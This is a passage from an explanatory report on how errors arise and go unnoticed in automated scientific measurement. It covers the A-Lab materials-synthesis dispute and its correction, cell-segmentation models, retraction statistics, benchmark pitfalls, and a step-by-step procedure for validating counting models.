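Leeman and colleagues fitted the diffraction data well with a known disordered compound and two by-products. That compound contains only a quarter as much nickel as the target, but they found that versions with other amounts of nickel fitted about equally well. The data could therefore rule out the predicted arrangement but not establish the exact composition.

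For a simpler target, Mg₃NiO₄, the data also give the composition. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion, and the size of the repeating unit changes almost linearly from one to the other. It is 4.214 ångströms (tenths of a nanometer) for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The published structure file gives 4.203, so the nickel share of the metal atoms is

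(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The target's share is 0.25, so the metals were present in about the right proportions. But the predicted ordered structure should also have a peak at 21.1°, and that peak is missing. The product was a random mixture of a kind chemists have studied for decades.

Whether these results count as successes depends on the definition. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered product as a success if it has the target's overall composition and basic crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues consider ordered and disordered versions to be different materials, because the arrangement of atoms can affect magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. By the first definition, Mg₃NiO₄ is a success and the zinc compound may well be one. Neither is a success by the second definition, and neither was new to science.

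### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted more data to support the original claims. He accepted that a person could produce better fits, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Nature* published a formal correction (*Author Correction*) in January 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analyzed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

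Correcting the record took people far longer than the 17 days of experiments. Chemists at two other universities examined the published patterns, the A-Lab team refitted its data by hand, and reviewers then checked the new analysis.

For each pattern, the team looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. In the 36 confirmed cases, it got a satisfactory fit only by including the target. In the four inconclusive cases, the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds to tell them apart, so A-Lab may still have been right. If the manual fits are right, A-Lab correctly reported that its target was present in 36 to 40 of the 40 cases, or 90% to 100%.

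This range is weak evidence of how well A-Lab measured the amounts. The corrected paper acknowledges that many samples contained prominent by-products and that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively. It still describes the analysis as generally reliable for identifying the main compound, but the critics' refit of the barium target contradicts this in at least one case.

The re-analysis also used the original eight-minute scans, so it tested A-Lab's interpretation of its data but not whether the data were good enough. Leeman and colleagues had recommended measuring which elements a new material contains as well as its structure, but the correction still relies on diffraction to confirm the 36 compounds.

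### Why the totals differ

Accounts of A-Lab give several totals, which differ in what they include.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 43 | 34 compounds that A-Lab reported as more than half of the powder, 7 that it reported as a smaller share, and 2 that people obtained afterward by changing the heating |
| 41 | The same list without the 2 that needed human help |
| 40 | The 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
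| 36 | The 40 without the 4 inconclusive compounds |

Removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ also reduced the number of targets from 58 to 57, and the success rate fell from 71% to 63%. The 36 compounds in the critics' table of faults are the 34 main-compound results plus the two that people obtained afterward, which is a different set from the 36 in the correction. A summary line in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still gives the old claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

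### Whether A-Lab made its targets, and whether they were new

Leeman and colleagues conclude that A-Lab correctly made at most three of its 58 targets, or 5%, while the A-Lab team reported 63%. Much of this gap comes from the definition of success, since the critics reject disordered products that the team accepts. The rest comes from disagreement about what the powders contained, mainly where the original fits were poor.

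The correction is probably the stronger evidence on that question, because the team had the original measurements and refitted all the reported successes, while the critics worked from traced graphs and refitted only some of them. The team was checking its own claims, but outside reviewers assessed the result. A-Lab probably made most of its targets in the looser sense, though not always in large amounts.

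The critics were largely right about novelty. After the removal of Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, 42 targets remain, counting the inconclusive ones and the two that needed human help. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a related compound for 38 of them. Some of these reports describe only a related compound, so the list doesn't prove that all 38 were known. One target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, turned out to be a natural mineral, which other researchers described in 2023. It is the only one of the critics' 36 in which they found none of the four faults.

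The team found no earlier reports of the other four targets: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues judged the original fits for the last three too poor to show that A-Lab had made them. The expected diffraction pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound without calcium, so they argue that the diffraction data can't show whether calcium entered the crystal.

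## Why did authors, reviewers and readers not notice?

A-Lab's critics found the poor fits by examining graphs that the team had published. Readers of a paper about cell counts usually have less to examine, often just a chart, an example image or two and a short description of the software. The authors have all the images but may see no reason to look at them again.

### Results that fit expectations

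A researcher who expects a drug to kill cells has an obvious reason to check the images if the cell count rises, but much less reason if it falls. There is little direct evidence of how often this uneven checking lets errors through in image analysis, though simple arithmetic suggests it could matter.

Suppose 100 laboratories each have an error in their pipeline. In 50 of them the error moves the result toward what the laboratory expected, and in the other 50 it makes the result surprising. If the laboratories recheck 80% of the surprising results and 10% of the expected ones, and every recheck finds the error, 10 errors remain among the surprising results and 45 among the expected ones. About 82% of the remaining errors would then support what the laboratories already believed.

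The nearest documented case comes from physics. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract quantum physics paper from Science after finding mistakes* (2024) describes a team that found "subtle mistakes" in how it had analyzed and filtered its data. The team was updating the experiment with better equipment and noticed the mistakes while analyzing the new data, without having set out to check the old paper. The case shows that an error can go unnoticed until researchers have another reason to return to the analysis, though it doesn't show that the physicists had expected their original result.

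Inattention also plays a part. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 authors who said that data-management errors had at least partly caused their retractions. The most common type of error was incorrect processing or analysis (16 of 85 respondents), and the most common cause was inattention (13 of 93). Fewer than 5% of the authors who received the survey started it, and it couldn't cover undetected errors.

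### What an example image can show

Many scientists and editors look at the figures early when they read a paper, according to *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* (2021). Authors understandably pick images that show the effect clearly, so they are less likely to include crowded or dim ones, on which models tend to do worst.

Choosing the examples at random wouldn't help much. If a model fails badly on one image in 20, a single example has a 5% chance of showing a failure, and three examples have a 14% chance. A reader would need to see 59 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random examples also wouldn't reveal a small constant bias, which is present in every image but too slight to notice.

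The checks described in published papers often test something other than the outlines. Kabatnik, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep visual proteomics reveals DNA replication stress as a hallmark*, studied a rare cancer in four organs of one patient. They adapted an existing segmentation model and trained a second model to recognize the cancer cells, using more than 1,000 hand-labeled cells from each organ. They report that the second model identified cell types with 95% accuracy, based on repeated tests on held-out labels and a pathologist's review, but this number doesn't measure the accuracy of the outlines. A figure shows one piece of tissue as a raw image, with outlines, and with cell types.

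Lacinski, Dziadowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial multiplexed immunofluorescence analysis reveals coordinated cellular networks associated with overall survival*, examined bone cancer that had spread to the lungs. They report 714,672 cells after segmentation with the tool DeepCell and "quality control". They then sorted the cells into 45 groups and checked these by laying them over the images.

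A 2022 study of the mouse brain, *Tsc1 Haploinsufficiency Leads to Pax2 Dysregulation in the Developing Murine Cerebellum*, used custom scripts in ImageJ, an image-analysis program, to automatically count one type of cell and measure the stained area as a stand-in for cell size. For another type, the researchers outlined ten randomly chosen cells per mouse by hand.

These descriptions give no reason to think the results are wrong. But a model can label cell types accurately while drawing every outline slightly too large, so a reader can't use an accuracy figure for one step to judge the other.

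### What methods sections leave out

*Imaging methods are vastly underreported in biomedical research* (Marqués, Pengo and Sanders, 2020) surveyed how microscopy was reported in 240 papers from eight journals, mostly published in late 2018 and early 2019. Of these papers, 185 contained original images. They devoted an average of 138 words to how the images were taken, about 7% of the methods text. Eleven papers, with 56 image figures in total, gave no information about how the images were taken.

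The team then applied a deliberately easy test. A paper passed if it gave basic details of the lens, the pixel size and, for fluorescence images, the wavelengths of light. Only 16.7% of 180 papers passed.

| Journal | Papers with images | Figures based on images | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biophysical Journal | 14 | 28% | 50% |
| Journal of Cell Biology | 29 | 72% | 38% |
| Development | 28 | 75% | 14% |
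| Nature Immunology | 18 | 22% | 11% |
| Developmental Cell | 32 | 69% | 9% |
| Journal of Neuroscience | 18 | 37% | 7% |
| Journal of Immunology | 17 | 21% | 6% |
| Developmental Biology | 29 | 79% | 3% |

The samples for individual journals are small, but neither heavy use of images nor journal rules guaranteed good reporting. All eight journals told authors to include enough detail for others to evaluate and repeat the work. The Journal of Cell Biology specifically required a measure of the lens's light-gathering ability, but 7 of its 29 papers with images left it out.

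These percentages cover how researchers took the images, not how they analyzed them. Marqués and colleagues observed that many papers said little or nothing about image processing and analysis, but didn't count these papers because the procedures varied too much to score. Most of the papers appeared before general-purpose models such as Cellpose, so the survey can't show how often authors now report a model's version or settings.

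*A comparative study on the use of microscopy*, which compared pharmacology and cell biology journals in 2021, found papers that described one microscopy technique when the authors had used another.

The missing settings matter because analysts can get different results from the same images. In *Comparison of Independent Analyses of Identical Image Sets Reveals Significant Analyst-to-Analyst Variability* (2025), Pengo, Kubow and colleagues gave analysts around the world identical artificial images and found that the analysts' results varied significantly.

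Microscopists have tried to set a clearer standard. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (2023) asks authors who use an established workflow to cite it, report the key settings, describe any manual steps and share example input and output. The checklist for machine learning also asks for access to the model and the data used to validate it. These requirements would make an analysis much easier to examine, though an author could choose example images on which the model happened to work well.

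### Images and code that others can't use

An outsider who wants to recount the cells in a published study needs the raw images. The code also helps, because it records choices that the methods section may omit.

In 2024, the Global BioImage Analysts' Society (GloBIAS) asked teams to reproduce image analyses from seven published papers. In *Reproducibility assessment of a published cell shape transition analysis workflow*, Miglietta, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a study of how crawling amoebas change shape. The images weren't public, so the team had to request them from the original authors. The original study named the method used to outline the cells but not its settings, and with the defaults the software sometimes split one amoeba into several objects.

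After extensive tuning, Miglietta and colleagues saw the same main change of shape as the original study, but their values for how much the cell's edge stretched were noticeably higher. In a second recording, the amoeba appeared to settle into its new shape earlier with poor outlines than with more accurate ones.

In *Assessing the reproducibility of a bioimage analysis workflow characterising tissue flow*, Ambroset, Valades-Cruz and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce the whole analysis from a fruit fly study, even though its code and some of its images were public. The image archive held only a single frame from a mutant embryo. The original authors also hadn't reported the design or training settings of the neural network they trained to outline the tissue.

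In another case, the code ran without errors, but the team couldn't tell whether it had worked. Schätz and Sugawara (2026), in *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics*, tested a model that predicts whether skin cells will divide or leave their layer of tissue. The program produced many files, but the documentation didn't explain what they should contain. The shared data also lacked the pixel size and the time between frames, both needed to calculate a cell's speed. The original paper came out before the checklists but met their minimum requirements for sharing data and code.

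In *Presynaptic actin nanostructures*, a fourth team reproduced only qualitative parts of a study of nerve-cell connections, even with frequent help from the study's corresponding author.

GloBIAS chose papers from major journals for their interesting methods, so these cases don't give a general failure rate. Also, the teams tested whether they could repeat the analyses, and a paper can be correct even if its analysis can't be repeated.

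Two counts from neighboring fields suggest that papers often leave out what readers need to check the results. *The state of play of reproducibility in Statistics* (2022) examined 18 papers in the journal *Biometrics* on analyzing brain scans. Fourteen shared code, but only five provided both working code and real data, which was enough to reproduce their results. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) examined 786 retracted papers in medical research. Of these, 89% had no data availability statement, and 38% didn't name the statistical software. Without a comparison group of sound papers, these figures can't show that poor reporting made errors more likely.

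### What reviewers can check

Journals publish so many papers without the details needed to judge their imaging results that Marqués and colleagues suspect reviewers take those results at face value. They inferred this without studying the reviews. Ambroset and colleagues also blame weak peer review for poor reporting. Yet they describe the biological conclusions of the fruit fly study as already validated by the experts who reviewed it. If those reviewers had only the public files, they couldn't have repeated the analysis either.

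Errors can go unnoticed even when they are visible in a figure. In 2025, a journal corrected the 2022 paper that introduced SyMBac, the program Hardo and colleagues later used to simulate bacteria. Two lines on a graph had each other's labels, so a model trained on synthetic images appeared noisier than one trained on human labels, when the opposite was true. The graph contradicted the panel beside it. The authors noticed the mistake themselves, and the correction appeared more than two years after the paper. A wrong cell count would not normally contradict anything else in the figure, because the charts and statistics all use that count.

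### Retractions and corrections

Arturo Casadevall, Grant Steen and Ferric Fang studied 423 retractions that involved error but no identified misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014) reports that the share caused by analytical errors rose from 12.2% before 2000 to 23.1% afterward. The researchers suggested that larger datasets might make such errors more likely.

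The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because shrinking categories raise the shares of the others. Over the same period, contamination fell from 27% to 11.5% of these retractions, and results that authors couldn't reproduce or explain fell from 23.3% to 11.5%. If the categories don't overlap, analytical errors rose only from about 25% to 30% of the retractions outside those two. Some authors may also now identify an analytical error where they would once have given no explanation.

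Newer counts use different categories, so they don't show whether the trend continued. Baldridge and colleagues reviewed 884 retraction notices for papers published from 2011 to early 2020, excluding gross misconduct. Of these notices, 42% described problems with producing or acquiring data and 28% with preparing or analyzing it. A bad cell outline could plausibly fall into either category. The people reviewing the notices initially disagreed about how to classify 32% of them.

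The 2026 study *Retractions in Rheumatology* attributed 57 of 381 retractions (15%) to data errors without misconduct. Such estimates depend heavily on the source. In 2012, Scientific American reported on a study that used outside evidence, such as misconduct investigations, to determine why journals had retracted papers. The study attributed 21% of retractions to error, while earlier studies had found shares 1.5 to 3 times as high.

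Retractions caused by image-analysis software are hard to find. Five non-systematic searches turned up three loosely related cases, none of which involved a model miscounting cells or outlining them incorrectly in a biological study.

The first began with a black rectangle that covered part of an image of a gel, a common laboratory test for proteins. The *Biochemical Journal* retracted the paper in 2014. Retraction Watch later reported that the lead author blamed a glitch in ImageJ and that a Duke University investigation found no misconduct. ImageJ's developer explained that pressing the backspace key fills a selected area with the background color, which is usually black. The authors no longer had the original image, and the journal let the retraction stand.

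The second case, *Retraction: Segmentation Technology of Nucleus Image Based on U-Net Network* (2025), is closer to the subject and concerns a model for outlining nuclei. Some of its training images were also in the test set, so the test didn't measure how well the model would do on new images. The authors raised the problem themselves, and the retraction came four years after publication.

In the third case, *Retraction: Molecular structure and dimeric organization of the Notch extracellular domain* (2025), the corresponding author reported concerns about an electron microscopy study. Harvard Medical School reviewed the work and found that the underlying data didn't match the paper's account of how the researchers had sorted images of a protein. In this case and the previous one, people with access to the original data were the first to report a problem.

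The searches for corrections mostly found corrections to images rather than to measurements. *Correction to "YTHDF1 Mediates N-Methyl-N-Nitrosourea-Induced Gastric Carcinogenesis"* (2025), for example, explains that the authors had used images from a different experiment and that their internal checks had missed the mix-up. An outsider can sometimes spot a misplaced image by comparing figures, but can't find a biased count that way.

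Authors also have reasons to keep quiet about errors. In Kovacs and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents gave the stress of their retraction the highest possible rating. Most had since improved how they handle data, but one recurring lesson they described was never to admit errors publicly.

### How common are silent errors?

The number of errors in the public record depends on much more than how many researchers make:

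recorded errors = papers × share with an error × share of those errors that someone finds × share of found errors that lead to a notice

Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers that rely on automated counts. If 10% contain a serious error, people find 1% of the errors, and 30% of those lead to a notice, there will be three notices. There would also be three if only 0.1% of the papers had a serious error, but people found all of them and the same share of those led to a notice. We therefore can't tell from the number of notices alone whether the field has 1,000 papers with serious errors or 10.

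Daniele Fanelli, who studies misconduct and retractions, similarly told Retraction Watch that the 423 retractions probably revealed more about which fields and countries had started retracting mistakes than about errors in general. Casadevall and colleagues also found papers that journals had not retracted after other researchers showed serious errors in them.

People found the best-documented silent errors by re-analyzing data that others had shared, including the gene-expression datasets, A-Lab's diffraction patterns and the outlines of embryos. Spatial transcriptomics may look unusually error-prone partly because its researchers share so much data. A field that keeps its images private could have just as many errors, with fewer of them discovered.

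The known cases can't be used to estimate the overall error rate either. People often re-analyze data because they already suspect a problem, and they can most easily test for errors that leave a trace, such as impossible gene pairs. A fair estimate would require drawing a random sample of published studies, obtaining the raw images, carefully recounting the cells and checking how many conclusions changed. Nobody has yet measured the rate for laboratory science as a whole.

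## How should a measurement model be validated?

A laboratory can check its model's cell counts itself by drawing a sample of its own images, having people count the cells by hand and comparing the results with the model's. A benchmark score, which developers calculate on a shared set of images with reference annotations, helps in choosing a model, but a laboratory can't use it to work out how far its own cell counts are from the truth.

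### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most benchmark scores are averages, and they depend on how the average is taken. Suppose a test set contains 80 images from one mouse, on which a model gets a Dice score of 0.90, and five images from each of four other mice, on which it gets 0.60. The average over all 100 images is 0.84, but the average over the five mice is 0.66. Reinke and colleagues describe ignoring this kind of grouping as a common mistake. They also note that TorchMetrics, a popular software library, by default pooled all the pixels in a dataset into one Dice score, so well-outlined large objects could hide errors in small ones.

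Overlap scores can also favor the wrong model when the goal is to count objects. In one illustration, a model that finds only one of three objects gets a higher Dice score than a model that finds all three, because the score is calculated from pixels rather than objects.

The same name can refer to different scores. In object detection, precision normally means correct detections divided by all detections. A 2018 competition on cell segmentation used the word for correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones, and several influential papers copied it. A model with 80 correct detections, 20 misses and 20 false detections has a precision of 0.80 by the usual definition and 0.67 by the other. Habit explains some choices of score. Reinke and colleagues found that 24% of the 138 image-analysis competitions they examined had based their choice on common practice.

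*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a better way to choose scores, developed by a consortium of 73 experts. The user answers questions about the task, such as whether exact boundaries matter, how large the objects are in pixels and how much annotators disagree. These answers form a "problem fingerprint", which a decision tree uses to select a set of scores. Planning radiation treatment requires accurate outlines, while following cells through a film may require only their centers, so the two tasks need different scores even if they use the same neural network.

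For outlining individual cells, the team recommends several scores with different weaknesses. One should measure how many cells the model found, and others how well it outlined them. An overlap score alone isn't enough to judge the outlines, so the team usually adds a boundary score, such as the share of the outline that lies within a set distance of the reference. If volume matters, it should be scored too.

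Nobody knows the best scores for a given task, so the team had to support its advice with expert agreement and worked examples. The framework also covers only how well a model's labels match reference labels, so a laboratory could follow all of it and still not know whether the drug effect it measured is right.

### How certain is the score?

Metrics Reloaded also recommends a confidence interval for every score, because a different set of test images would have given a somewhat different score. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a major conference on medical imaging. More than half didn't assess how much performance varied, and only one paper reported confidence intervals.

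Without them, it's hard to know whether one model is really better than another. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method claimed that it beat existing ones. In 53% of the segmentation papers, the estimated probability that this claim was false exceeded 5%. A 5% threshold is fairly strict, so this doesn't mean that half of the claims were wrong.

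A reliable confidence interval for a model's performance can require from a few dozen to several thousand test cases, depending on the score, how it is averaged and the type of task. This range comes from *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks.

A simple calculation shows why a handful of images is rarely enough. Suppose a model's error in the cell count varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the images are independent and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the model's average error is:

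| Test images | Uncertainty in the average error |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 25 points |
| 20 | ± 4.7 points |
| 100 | ± 2.0 points |

With three images, a laboratory couldn't distinguish an accurate model from one that misses a fifth of the cells.

### Good scores without biology

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answers in one dataset but isn't what the test is supposed to measure. If a laboratory photographed all its treated dishes on one day and all its untreated dishes on another, a model might tell them apart by a difference in lamp brightness.

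In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this problem in models that summarize microscope images. These models turn each image into a long list of numbers, which researchers can use to find drugs or genes with similar effects. The team compared trained models with deliberately crude alternatives, including networks with random settings and simple statistics on pixel brightness.

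The RxRx3-core benchmark uses images of cells in which researchers disabled different genes. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, and it scores well if genes known to be related get similar lists. Untrained vision transformers, a common type of network, did about as well as trained ones, including OpenPhenom, which had learned from microscope images. Even a single layer of random filters was competitive. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any biology.

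Training can still help. Two private models trained on large in-house collections had about 1.5 times the recall of the others on the same benchmark, though one of the paper's authors works for their developer. Trained models also did better on HEST-1k, a benchmark for predicting gene activity from images of tumor tissue. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured activity in a version that groups neighboring patches of tissue.

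| Tumor | Number of cells alone | Best untrained image model | Best model trained on tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Prostate | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Skin | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Colon | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Simply counting the cells gave three-quarters of the best model's score in prostate tumors, but less than a third in kidney tumors. The best model scored higher on prostate tumors, yet it beat the cell count by about twice as much on kidney tumors (0.26 against 0.12), which a reader couldn't tell from the model's scores alone.

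Svatko and colleagues recommend reporting crude baselines like these alongside every score. A laboratory can do the same for a counting model. If the total brightness of an image predicts the hand count almost as well as the model does, the test images are probably too easy to show whether the model can separate crowded cells.

### Why correlation misleads

Papers often compare automated counts with hand counts by reporting a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line, which can have any positive slope. A model that returns exactly 70% of every true count therefore correlates perfectly with accurate hand counts, even though it misses 30% of the cells.

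Correlation also depends on which images are in the test. If hand counts are accurate and the model's errors are random, then

correlation = SD of true counts / √(SD of true counts² + SD of errors²)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 20 cells. If the true counts vary widely, with a standard deviation of 100, the correlation is 0.98. If they vary by only 10, it is 0.45. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so a laboratory can raise the correlation just by adding some very sparse and very crowded images.

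A Bland–Altman plot, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, shows agreement instead. For each image, the analyst subtracts the hand count from the model's count and plots this difference against the mean of the two counts. One horizontal line marks the average difference, which estimates the bias. Two more mark the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

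About 95% of images should fall between these limits if the differences follow a bell curve and don't depend on the size of the count. The horizontal axis uses the mean because plotting against the hand count can create a false trend. When a person overcounts the cells, the hand count goes up and the difference goes down.

For the model that finds 70% of cells, the plot would contain points like these:

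| Hand count | Model's count | Mean of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 42.5 | −15 |
| 100 | 70 | 85 | −30 |
| 150 | 105 | 127.5 | −45 |
| 200 | 140 | 170 | −60 |

All the points lie below zero on a downward-sloping line, so the model misses more cells when there are more to find. The standard limits of agreement don't describe such a trend well. Plotting the ratio of the two counts is better, and here that ratio is 0.7 for every image.

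The plot is most useful when the analyst colors the points by experimental group. In the earlier example, a treatment makes cells clump, so the model finds 90% of untreated cells but only 70% of treated ones. If each group has three images with 100, 150 and 200 cells, the correlation across all six images is 0.90. Many readers would find that reassuring, even though the model's counts show a false 22% loss of cells. On a plot of ratios, the two groups would form separate lines at 0.9 and 0.7.

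Neither method can reveal an error that the model shares with the people who counted by hand. If the model and the people both miss faint nuclei, the differences between their counts will be close to zero.

### A good detection score and a poor measurement

*Comparative evaluation of YOLOv8, YOLOv11, and RT-DETR for automated microcarrier colonization assessment* (Fernández de Sevilla, Valero and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result, so the two can be compared. Microcarriers are tiny beads on which cells grow in a bioreactor. Technicians track the growth by measuring the percentage of beads that have at least one cell attached. The team trained 12 models to find the beads and label each as colonized or empty.

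The best model scored 0.787 out of 1 on a standard detection measure in the test images. But its estimates of the percentage colonized were off by an average of 11.75 percentage points per image, even though the team had tuned the model's settings to reduce this error. The estimates also followed the manual values poorly, with an *R*² of 0.32.

The Bland–Altman analysis showed that the model's estimates were about 5 points too low on average, with limits of agreement from about −22 to +13.5 points. If a person would report 60% colonization, the model might report from about 38% to 74%. The model labeled 582 colonized beads as empty but only 348 empty beads as colonized, which helps explain the bias.

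The real spread may be even wider. If the team calculated the limits in the usual way, the limits imply a root-mean-square error of about 10 points. The average absolute error can't exceed the root-mean-square error, so the reported average of 11.75 points is inconsistent with those limits.

Fernández de Sevilla and colleagues conclude that such models can reliably quantify colonization. Their results support the weaker claim that the model may be good enough to follow a large change over several days. Averaging several images would reduce the random error but not the bias.

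### A validation procedure

No single test catches every kind of error, so a laboratory needs several. The table lists eight steps.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on the study's own images | Failure on unfamiliar cells, stains or magnifications | Rare failures that aren't in the sample |
| 2. Keep whole experiments, animals or batches out of training | Scores inflated by near-duplicate images | Flaws that all the batches share |
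| 3. Sample every condition | Errors that differ between the groups | Differences too small for the sample to show |
| 4. Blind the annotators | Labels that lean toward the expected result | Habits that affect every image, such as skipping dim nuclei |
| 5. Compare the final quantity | Errors that overlap scores hide, and mistakes in later steps | Errors that cancel in the test but not elsewhere |
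| 6. Include samples of known content | Bias that the model and annotators share | Problems that occur only in real samples |
| 7. Compare with a second measuring method | Errors that come from the images themselves | Errors that both methods share |
| 8. Repeat after any change of microscope, stain or software | A sudden shift partway through a study | Gradual drift and changes nobody recorded |

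The laboratory should choose its test images at random, because people tend to pick clear ones. If it also trains or adjusts the model, the test images must come from different experiments than the training images. Fernández de Sevilla and colleagues took three images at each sampling point and randomly assigned images to training and testing. With 70% of the images in the training set, the chance that it included at least one of the other two images from a test image's sampling point is 1 − 0.3², or about 91%. The team argues that the variety of bioreactors, days and cell donors limits the problem, but images from the same sampling point can still be in both sets, so the model might do worse on a new culture.

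Sampling every condition takes a lot of labor. A laboratory needs about 200 hand-marked nuclei in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model finds 90% of untreated nuclei but only 80% of treated ones. It needs about 1,800 in each group if the rates are 90% and 87%. The real numbers are higher because nuclei in the same image tend to share the same problems. A laboratory looking for a 5% drug effect therefore needs to mark far more nuclei than one looking for a 50% effect.

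A colleague can blind the annotators by renaming the image files and mixing the groups together, though this works less well if the treatment visibly changes the cells. Annotators should also work without seeing the model's outlines, which might influence their own. The laboratory should write down its rules for difficult cases too. *Presynaptic actin nanostructures* reports marking structures by hand in about 35 images to repeat someone else's study, and concludes that authors need to publish their annotations and the criteria behind them.

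The comparison should then cover the number that will appear in the paper. If that number is the ratio of treated to untreated cells, the laboratory should calculate it from both the hand counts and the model's counts of the same images. This also tests the size filters and unit conversions applied after segmentation.

Samples of known content can reveal errors that hand counts can't. A blank slide should give a count of zero, and beads of a certified size should be measured at that size. Diluting a cell suspension by half should halve the count, but a model that finds 70% of cells would pass this test, because dilution checks only whether counts are proportional to the true number. The laboratory therefore also needs a sample whose absolute count it knows. Synthetic images have known contents too, though they may be easier to analyze than real ones.

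A second method should work as differently as possible from the first. A flow cytometer, for example, counts cells one at a time as they pass through a laser beam, so cells that overlapped in a dish don't cause the same counting errors. It can still undercount if cells are lost while being detached from the dish. In spatial transcriptomics, protein stains can serve as the second method, and looking for pairs of genes that no single cell should express together offers a partial check.

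The simplest safeguard for software updates is to keep a fixed set of hand-counted images and run every new version on it. This won't catch errors caused by a change in the microscope or stain, because the old images stay the same. To catch those, the laboratory has to photograph the same sample with the old and new setups or test the model on new images.

### Three test images

*Deep learning-supported image quantification of epithelial cell shapes* (Jahn, Hofherr and colleagues, 2026) shows how much evidence about a measurement model can lie outside its main score. The team wanted to automatically measure a difference in cell borders in sheets of dog kidney cells. The borders between normal cells are wavy, while those between cells lacking a gene linked to polycystic kidney disease look smoother.

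The researchers first tried existing tools. Cellpose-SAM drew strong outlines with little setup but smoothed away some of the fine waves they wanted to measure, so they trained their own model to mark the borders. Their model got a Dice score of 0.851 on a test set of just three images.

The model found 94.6% of the border pixels that people had marked, but only 77.3% of the pixels it marked were correct, so it marked about 22% more pixels than people did (94.6 / 77.3 ≈ 1.22). This probably mattered little here, because the software thinned every border to a single line before measuring its shape, but it would seriously bias a study of border thickness.

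Three images are too few to show how the model performs across a large study, but the team made other checks. Nine researchers looked through the outlines and found no systematic errors. In a random sample of 5,477 detected cells, only 24 (0.4%) were wrongly merged, split or otherwise badly outlined. This error rate applies only to cells that had passed the software's filters. In a separate check of 12 images, the filters had excluded 734 of 1,173 cells (62.6%), mostly because they touched the edge of the image.

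The team applied the same filters to every group and suggests collecting more samples to make up for the lost cells. More samples would restore the number of cells but wouldn't remove any bias in which cells the filters keep. For example, larger cells are more likely to touch an edge, so the remaining cells may be smaller than average.

The most relevant check tested the final measurement, waviness. People who didn't know which cells they were looking at sorted 108 images into normal cells, cells without the gene, and cells in which the team had restored it, and got 87 right. The automated measure put the three groups in the same order as the people had. This agreement is better evidence than the Dice score that the pipeline measures something real, although it doesn't show that the measured differences are the right size. Some of the agreement may come from the method's design, because the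 team had adjusted one of its settings by asking five laboratory members to judge the results by eye.

### Checklists and how researchers use them

Checklists can help readers see which of these tests a team has done. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* sorts its advice into minimal, recommended and ideal levels. For machine learning, the minimal level requires access to the model and validation data. The recommended level adds the exact version number of an established workflow and a discussion, ideally with a test, of how the model performs on the team's own data. A paper can therefore meet every minimal requirement without giving any evidence that its measurements are right.

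The best available evidence on checklist uptake comes from medical imaging, where checklists have been in use longer. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of models that look for disease around dental implants in X-rays, scored studies on a 40-item checklist called CLAIM and found that they met 73% of the items on average. A study can score well on a checklist and still lack the most important evidence, which is a test on data from an outside source. The reviewed studies nearly always described their models and training, but none had run such a test.

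Regulators can demand more than journals usually do. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they seek approval for medical devices that use AI. Research laboratories have no such requirement when they report cell counts.

### Does validation cost more than it saves?

Careful validation could take more labor than automation saves. In the bead study, a technician needs about 10 minutes to assess one image and assesses at least three a day, so routine counting takes at least half an hour per day of culture. At the same speed, labeling the study's 699 images would take about 117 hours, equivalent to up to 233 days of routine counting.

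But most of that labor went into training the model. The test set was 15% of the images, or about 105, which would take 17.5 hours to label. A laboratory that uses an existing model without further training would only have to label the test set. It would make up those hours after 35 days of culture, provided the model was accurate enough to use.

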